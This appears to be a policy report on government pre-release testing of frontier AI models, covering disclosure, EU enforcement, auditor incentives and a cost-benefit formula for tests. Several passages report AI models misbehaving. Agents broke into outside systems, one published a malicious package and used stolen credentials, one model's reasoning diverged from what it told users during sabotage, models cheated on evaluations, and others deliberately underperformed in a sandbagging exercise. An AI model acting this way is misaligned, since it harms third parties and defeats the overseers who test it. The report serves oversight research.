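The halt doesn't seem to have covered Chinese models at first, since CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. There are reasonable grounds for keeping an assessment of a new American model secret. A report on an unfixed flaw would help attackers, and companies may share more if they know the results will stay private. But CAISI could keep a flaw from attackers by withholding its details for a few weeks, rather than the whole assessment indefinitely.

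The administration has been just as reluctant to explain how it tests. It declined to give Protect Democracy key documents about its testing framework, despite a September agreement between the two, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked companies to withhold their models from AISI. The Commerce Secretary had earlier invited the head of that office to help manage CAISI, according to the report relayed by Reuters.

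Very few people can therefore act on the findings of an American test. European regulators and hospitals could read the statistician's objections to aducanumab and reach their own decisions. If a CAISI employee had similar doubts about a model today, and the developer and the White House both disagreed, probably nobody else would learn of those doubts.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

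These powers still differ from the FDA's. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a model, so the Commission has to find a problem and build a case while people are already using the product.

The first test of the powers concerns the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that came to light in summer 2026. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, partly to learn whether the break-ins had affected any organizations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

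The Act exempts research, so it may not cover the agents' escape, which happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question when the inquiry became public, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contested the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the companies win the argument over the exemption, the Commission will have little power over the period before release, when government testers do some of their most useful work.

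The United States may also be moving away from purely voluntary arrangements. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A reporting duty is narrower than a right to test, and its value will depend on whether anyone enforces it.

### How dependence can soften a tester

A tester that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

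Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Because the factory chose and paid the auditor, an auditor who reported bad news could lose a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to test the effect of changing this arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

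They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory couldn't choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

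The other factories kept the old system. The engineers measured pollution there too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit, when the true readings were often above it. They wrongly reported that a factory was within the limit about 29% of the time. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not just from which auditors took part.

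Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters. A standard deviation measures how much pollution varied between factories, so this was a modest improvement.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. That makes its results harder to apply to AI. The auditors depended on factories for money, whereas taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI. But these institutes still depend on developers for access. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research also needed an invitation, and they acknowledged that this had affected some of their editing.

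AISI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that a tester can depend on a developer and still publish findings the developer dislikes. In August it published a detailed account of how Mythos 5 had attacked real people, which was unwelcome to Anthropic and embarrassing for AISI. A month later it lost early access to the next version. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating, and the White House's request is a better explanation. But AISI's staff can't be sure of that, and they may remember the loss of access the next time they write a critical report.

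Some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. A second institute could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, as the engineers repeated the auditors' measurements. Randomly assigning testers to developers would be harder, because only a few organizations can test an advanced model well. A developer could instead commit in advance to giving a named tester access to its next three models, whatever the tester says about the first.

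### The case for voluntary cooperation

Voluntary testing has produced results that a legal right of access might not have. A law has to define what a company must hand over, and a company that dislikes the law can refuse to hand over anything more. A legislator writing rules in 2023 probably would not have thought to require the live filter scores and the list of known weaknesses that Anthropic later gave government testers.

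Cooperation can also be faster than enforcement. OpenAI fixed the most serious flaw CAISI found in one business day. About five months after the summer's first incident, the European Commission was still deciding whether to open an investigation. The comparison is a little unfair, because finding out who was to blame takes longer than fixing a flaw. Still, a developer that expects a penalty may have its lawyers check every message to the testers before sending it.

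Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but it can't easily force an American company to hand over an unreleased model in California. A company that found the condition too burdensome could delay its British launch, and British testers would then see the model only after its release elsewhere.

These are good arguments for keeping cooperation, but they don't show that it must replace legal power. Drug sponsors meet FDA staff, ask for advice and change their trials partly because they know the agency can refuse to approve their drugs. A law could guarantee a basic level of access, such as two weeks with the model before release, and leave developers free to offer more, though some might then offer only the minimum. Working closely also has dangers, as the FDA's work with Biogen shows.

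### Deterrence

A company that expects an outside check may test more carefully beforehand. From its point of view, extra testing is worthwhile when

*cost of the extra testing < reduction in the chance of being caught × cost of being caught*

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an outside tester would find a serious flaw in its model, which would delay the launch and cost $50 million. For $1 million, the developer could run extra tests that would halve that chance. The tests would save an average of $2.5 million in delay costs, so it runs them. The outside tester now finds a serious flaw in 5% of models instead of 10%. The prospect of outside testing led the developer to find the other flaws first, but counting only the tester's discoveries would make the tester seem half as useful as before.

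The effect depends on the consequences of being caught. If the tester can neither delay the launch nor publish its results, those consequences may be minor, and the developer has little reason to prepare. The halt to CAISI's public reports may therefore have weakened the companies' own testing as well as left the public less informed, although the June order against Anthropic probably had the opposite effect on that testing.

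Good evidence for deterrence comes from other fields. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for randomly chosen villages to be told before construction that they would certainly be audited. He then had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads to estimate what they actually cost. The share of spending that went missing was eight percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit. Most of this improvement happened before the auditors had found anything.

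The same experiment shows how deterrence can go wrong. In the villages that expected an audit, officials' relatives were more likely to get jobs on the project, perhaps because auditors could detect missing money more easily than favouritism. An AI developer could similarly concentrate on the hacking and biology tests that governments run, and neglect other dangers. It might even avoid looking for problems if it had to give the results to an outsider.

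There is public evidence of the effect in at least one AI case. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing files for METR, before METR had examined them. Most such discoveries would never become public, because a developer that fixes a flaw before the outside test has no reason to announce that it was worried about the testers.

Researchers could look for the effect by checking whether developers test hacking more thoroughly than dangers that no government examines. But developers may do that anyway, because hacking is one of the most dangerous things their models can do. A cleaner method would copy Olken, choosing at random which models will get a full government test and telling the developers months in advance. With only a few major releases a year, it would take a long time to learn much this way.

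## An estimate of what a short government test adds

The marginal value of a pre-release test depends on six quantities:

*marginal value = p × (1 − d) × g × a × H − C*

- *p* is the chance that a release has a serious flaw of a given kind before anyone tests it.
- *d* is the developer's detection rate, the share of those flaws that its own tests find.
- *g* is the tester's detection rate among the flaws that the developer missed.
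- *a* is the chance that a discovery leads to effective action.
- *H* is the harm that the action avoids.
- *C* is the cost of the test.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate like this for government AI testing. The numbers below are judgements made for this report, and half of the main inputs are guesses.

Suppose p = 0.3, d = 0.7, g = 0.5 and a = 0.8. Of 100 releases, 30 have the flaw. The developer finds 21 of these, which it presumably fixes, and misses nine. The tester finds half of the nine, or 4.5 on average, and 80% of those discoveries lead to effective action, so testing prevents 3.6 flawed releases. If shared blind spots (problems that both teams miss for the same reason) cut g to 0.2, testing prevents 1.4. Even when g is 0.5, about 96 of every 100 tests change nothing, so a long run of uneventful tests is poor evidence that testing is useless.

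The formula leaves out deterrence, which can raise d and so hide part of a tester's value.

### Measuring g on the developer's misses

It would be easier to measure a tester on all flaws, for example by giving it models with known flaws and counting how many it finds. But this exaggerates its contribution if both teams tend to find the same easy ones:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
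| In 100 releases | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Missed by the developer | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Tester's detection rate | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| Developer's misses that the tester finds | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

This tester finds half of all flaws but only 17% of those the developer missed. With a = 0.8, it averts 1.2 flawed releases per 100. Using the 50% figure instead would give an estimate of 3.6.

People who work separately often fail on the same hard cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran them all on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, roughly ten times as many as if their errors had been unrelated. The students were writing software, not looking for flaws in it, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to AI testing,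 but the tendency to fail on the same cases probably does.

Shared tools increase the overlap. Souly and colleagues built AISI's sabotage tests on Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, and used them on Anthropic's models. They added their own software to make the scenarios more realistic, which should help. But if Petri tends to miss some kind of situation, Anthropic and AISI may both miss it.

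The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between outside assessments that check the developer's methods and those that use different ones. Checking the methods can reveal mistakes in how the developer applied them, as METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey did. Finding a flaw that those methods can't detect requires different methods.

A specialist team can also be more useful than its overall detection rate suggests. CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking. A team that is good at such combinations might find only a tenth of all flaws but half of those the developer missed.

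Developers and testers could estimate g after a model's release. If a tester reports five flaws that the developer had missed, and people discover another 15 in the year after release, the tester found five of 20, so g is about 0.25. The true figure would be lower, because some flaws are never discovered.

### Estimates for four kinds of problem

Each cell below gives a low, middle and high judgement. The values of d run from high to low because a developer that finds more leaves less for the tester to find. A dagger (†) marks a guess, and the other inputs have at least some support in the record.

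| Problem | p | d | g | a | Flawed releases averted per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 0.5 / 0.8 / 0.95 | 0.8 / 0.6 / 0.4 † | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 9.6 / 41 |
| Underrated capability | 0.03 / 0.1 / 0.25 † | 0.9 / 0.7 / 0.5 † | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 † | 0.01 / 0.6 / 7 |
| Hidden harmful tendencies | 0.05 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.7 † | 0.01 / 0.6 / 9 |
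| Withheld evidence | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.3 † | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.2 † | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.9 † | 0.001 / 0.15 / 6 |

The low and high results hold only if all four inputs are at their worst or best together, which is unlikely. The rows also shouldn't be added together, because one release can have several flaws and the harms differ.

**Weak safeguards.** A serious flaw here means an attack that works across many forbidden requests and takes an expert days, not months, to develop. The values of p are high because AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had examined. The middle value is still below 1 because some of those vulnerabilities were probably minor and the best safeguards now take much more effort to break.

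The detection rate d is a guess because OpenAI didn't say how many of the flaws it already knew about when AISI reported them. The evidence for g is better, since government teams found new attacks on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's biology safeguards and Anthropic's classifiers. But the companies chose which cases to publish, and some testers had months. A week-long test probably does worse, so 0.5 may be too high.

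Developers usually respond to this kind of finding. An AISI researcher told The Star that companies try to fix the problems and report back. But a fix can fail, and AISI couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. H may also be small, because an attacker who finds one route closed can look for another. The middle result of 9.6 therefore doesn't mean that testing makes ten releases in 100 safe.

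**Underrated capability** means that a developer rates its model below a danger threshold when the model is above it. The middle value of p is low because developers have sometimes treated a model as dangerous without definitive evidence, as OpenAI did when it treated ChatGPT Agent as a biological risk. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they rate a model too low.

The best support for g is AISI's work on computing budgets, where larger token limits revealed much more hacking ability. A tester needs enough access to repeat this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers have to share a single connection to the model, which limits how much they can run. For those testers, g is probably closer to 0.2.

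The value of *a* is a guess, because no public case shows a government test changing a developer's rating. A developer could also object that the model cheated to get its high score. AISI reads transcripts by hand to rule this out and says no model has yet cheated undetected, but warns that this review may not keep up, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

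**Hidden harmful tendencies.** Several models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems during tests in 2026, so such tendencies are not rare, though the middle value of 0.2 for p is a rough estimate from a few incidents. The best evidence for d is Anthropic's admission that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed when it attacked real systems. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. But it had noticed milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, so d isn't zero.

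An outside team may not do much better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI exercise in which testers had 160 person-hours to determine which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They judged only one correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagging the other three as underperforming. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the one they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly.

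That exercise was harder than most real cases because an opposing team had built the models to fool the testers, but easier because the testers knew what they were looking for. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of testers and ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. Evaluation awareness is another reason the values of g here are low.

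Access to a model's reasoning should raise g. AISI looked at cases in which Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt from a history that included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of them, the model's reasoning didn't match what it told the user, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A tester who saw only the final answers could easily have missed the mismatch.

The value of a is a guess, since retraining a model takes longer than adjusting a filter and may not work. H also has a limit here that mostly doesn't apply in the other rows. Axios reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack happened during such tests.

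**Withheld evidence.** Here d is the chance that the developer corrects the record itself before release. Companies sometimes hold back important results even from a regulator with legal powers, as Bayer did with aprotinin, but the drug cases don't show how often this happens. For AI, both p and d are guesses.

The middle value of g is only 0.05 because running a model seldom reveals that a document is missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) judges that audits at its lower levels of assurance can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. An audit at its lowest level typically takes a few weeks and includes some internal documents and interviews with key staff, which is more access than many government tests have. The high value of 0.3 assumes access like that of the METR and Redwood investigators at OpenAI.

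An experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, also suggests that access matters most for this kind of problem. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internal activity each auditor saw, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Access to internal activity was decisive in one task, where the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different one. In another, which measured whether a model treated two groups differently, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more.

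The models in both tasks were small classifiers, far simpler than a commercial AI model, so the experiment is evidence of the effect's direction but only weak evidence of its size. It also covers only altered results, which at least leave something to examine, and not results that the developer never mentions.

### Which input matters most

The formula multiplies p, g and a, so doubling any of them doubles the harm averted. The input whose plausible values differ most therefore matters most. The table shows how many times larger the result becomes when one input moves from its low judgement to its high one and the others stay fixed.

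| Problem | p | 1 − d | g | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | 1.9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Underrated capability | 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Hidden harmful tendencies | 10 | 2.3 | 15 | 3.5 |
| Withheld evidence | 15 | 4 | 30 | 3 |

For three of the four problems, g matters most. Governments and developers can also improve it more easily than the other inputs, through better access, more time and testers whose skills differ from the developer's. In the worked example, raising g from 0.2 to 0.5 does as much good as testing two and a half times as many models.

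For underrated capability, p matters most, and outsiders could narrow it down if developers published more of their borderline ratings.

When the developer's detection rate is already high, a small increase greatly reduces the number of flaws left for the tester. An increase from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, halves that number.

H could vary by more than any of these, since the harm might be a stolen database or a pandemic. H largely determines whether a test is worth its cost, but it matters less when choosing between two ways to test for the same problem, because it is then much the same for both.

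### How far the drug record carries over

None of the drug figures can go straight into the formula. For example, Ebrahim found that 35% of published reanalyses changed a trial's conclusion. That figure corresponds to p × (1 − d) × g, not g alone, because a changed conclusion requires a trial with a flaw, a research team that missed it and a reanalysis that found it. In the worked example, that product is only 4.5%.

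The differences between the two fields push the estimate for AI in both directions:

| Difference | Input affected | Effect on the estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Published reanalyses are a selected sample | p × (1 − d) × g | Lower |
| The FDA has raw data, and AI testers seldom get full transcripts | g, mainly for withheld evidence | Lower |
| The FDA has months, and AI testers often have days | g | Lower |
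| The FDA can refuse approval | a | Lower |
| AI testers can attack the product directly | g for safeguards and capability | Higher |
| AI testers can repeat tests cheaply | g and C | Higher |
| Developers can repair a model's safeguards quickly | a for safeguards | Higher |

The FDA's power to refuse approval also gives sponsors a reason to correct problems before they apply, an effect the table leaves out. AI developers in the United States have less reason to do this, so they may leave more problems for an outside tester to find. That would raise the marginal value of testing, even though the products would start out less safe.

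Repeating a test costs much less in AI than in drug trials. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a set of public tests for AI agents, cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 a run, while each patient in a large drug trial can cost thousands of dollars. But repeating a test only reduces chance error.

Direct attacks also produce findings that are hard to dispute, because the developer's engineers can run a working attack from the tester and confirm that it works. By contrast, the argument over rosiglitazone lasted for years partly because it depended on how to count a small number of heart attacks.

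For weak safeguards, these advantages probably outweigh the short time and the lack of legal power, so the drug record may understate what a government test adds. For withheld evidence, nearly every difference puts the AI tester at a disadvantage, so the drug record is better treated as an upper limit. For underrated capability, the drug record is somewhere between an underestimate and an upper limit. Drug approval offers almost no guidance on hidden tendencies, because a drug can't recognise that it is being tested, as an AI model might.

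### What a test costs

If CAISI spent its whole budget of $10 million a year on 20 evaluations, each would cost $500,000. Dividing this by the chance that the test averts a flawed release gives the harm at which it breaks even:

*break-even harm = C ÷ (p × (1 − d) × g × a)*

In the worked example, a $500,000 test breaks even if a flawed release does about $14 million of harm, or $35 million if g is 0.2. With the middle judgements, the break-even harm is about $5 million for weak safeguards, $83 million for underrated capability, $89 million for hidden tendencies and $333 million for withheld evidence. Each figure assumes the test looks for only one kind of problem, so a test that covers several would break even at a lower amount of harm.

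Thorough testing could cost more than CAISI can afford. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year. Realistic hacking tests can be especially expensive. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that for a harder version of a popular benchmark, it would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about ten flaws would cost at least as much as an average CAISI evaluation.

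Delay can cost far more than staff and computing. If a developer lost $5 million (an invented figure) for each day a launch slipped, a week's delay would raise the total cost to $35.5 million and the break-even harm in the worked example to almost $1 billion. Much of the developer's loss wouldn't be a loss to society, because customers would use an older model or a competitor's instead. Still, a test that fits into the developer's existing schedule is much better value than one that delays the launch.

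Testing also creates a security risk, since thieves may target the testers. If one test in 1,000 led to a theft that did $100 million of damage, this would add $100,000 to the average cost of a test. The theft rate and the damage figure are both guesses, and a theft of the most capable models could do much more damage.

The evidence on accidents is more concrete. AISI acknowledged that in its July incident, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. In a test that an outside partner built for Anthropic, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. If one test in 50 caused a $5 million accident, the expected cost of each test would rise by another $100,000.

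The formula makes it easy to overlook false alarms. With the middle judgements for hidden tendencies, the tester finds a problem the developer missed in 1.4 of every 100 releases. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 80 sound releases, it raises four false alarms, nearly three for each useful discovery. These waste the developer's time and could teach it to ignore the tester, so a testing team that tries to raise g by flagging more models may lower a.

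### When people take a pass as proof of safety

A clean result should often change people's minds only slightly. In the worked example, nine of 100 releases still have the flaw after passing the developer's own tests. Among releases that also pass the government's test, the share is 4.7%, or 7.3% if g is 0.2. For hidden tendencies, using the middle judgements, a pass lowers the share only from 14% to about 13%.

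The danger is that people treat a pass as proof and drop their own precautions. A bank might give a model access to customer accounts without a human check because it has heard that the government tested it. The flaws that the tester missed would then do more harm than if nobody had run the test. This cancels the test's benefit once the harm from each missed flaw rises by more than

*g × a ÷ (1 − g)*

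With g = 0.5 and a = 0.8, the harm would have to rise by 80% to cancel the test's benefit, which seems unlikely. With g = 0.2, a rise of 20% would be enough. With the middle judgements for hidden tendencies, a rise of only 4% would be enough, so even a small loss of caution could make the test worse than useless. The test is therefore most likely to do more harm than good where it is least able to detect problems.

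How much caution people would lose is a guess. Financial auditing gives reason to worry, because many people believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues call this the "expectations gap" and want AI auditors to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

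Secrecy makes the misunderstanding more likely. If a developer announces that CAISI tested its model and CAISI publishes nothing, customers can't tell whether the testers spent three days or three weeks, or whether they looked at anything besides hacking.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors rate the confidence each audit supports on a four-level scale and list the assumptions behind the audit. Its conclusions would lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, which for an AI system can happen within days or weeks. The highest level, meant to rule out deception by the company, isn't yet feasible.

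A government tester could adopt most of this without a formal scale. It could report, for instance, that four people attacked the biology safeguards for eight days, could see the filter's scores, and found no attack that worked across many requests. It could add that they didn't test how the model behaves when it works unsupervised. That statement would help an attacker very little, and the bank would know from it which of its own checks to keep.
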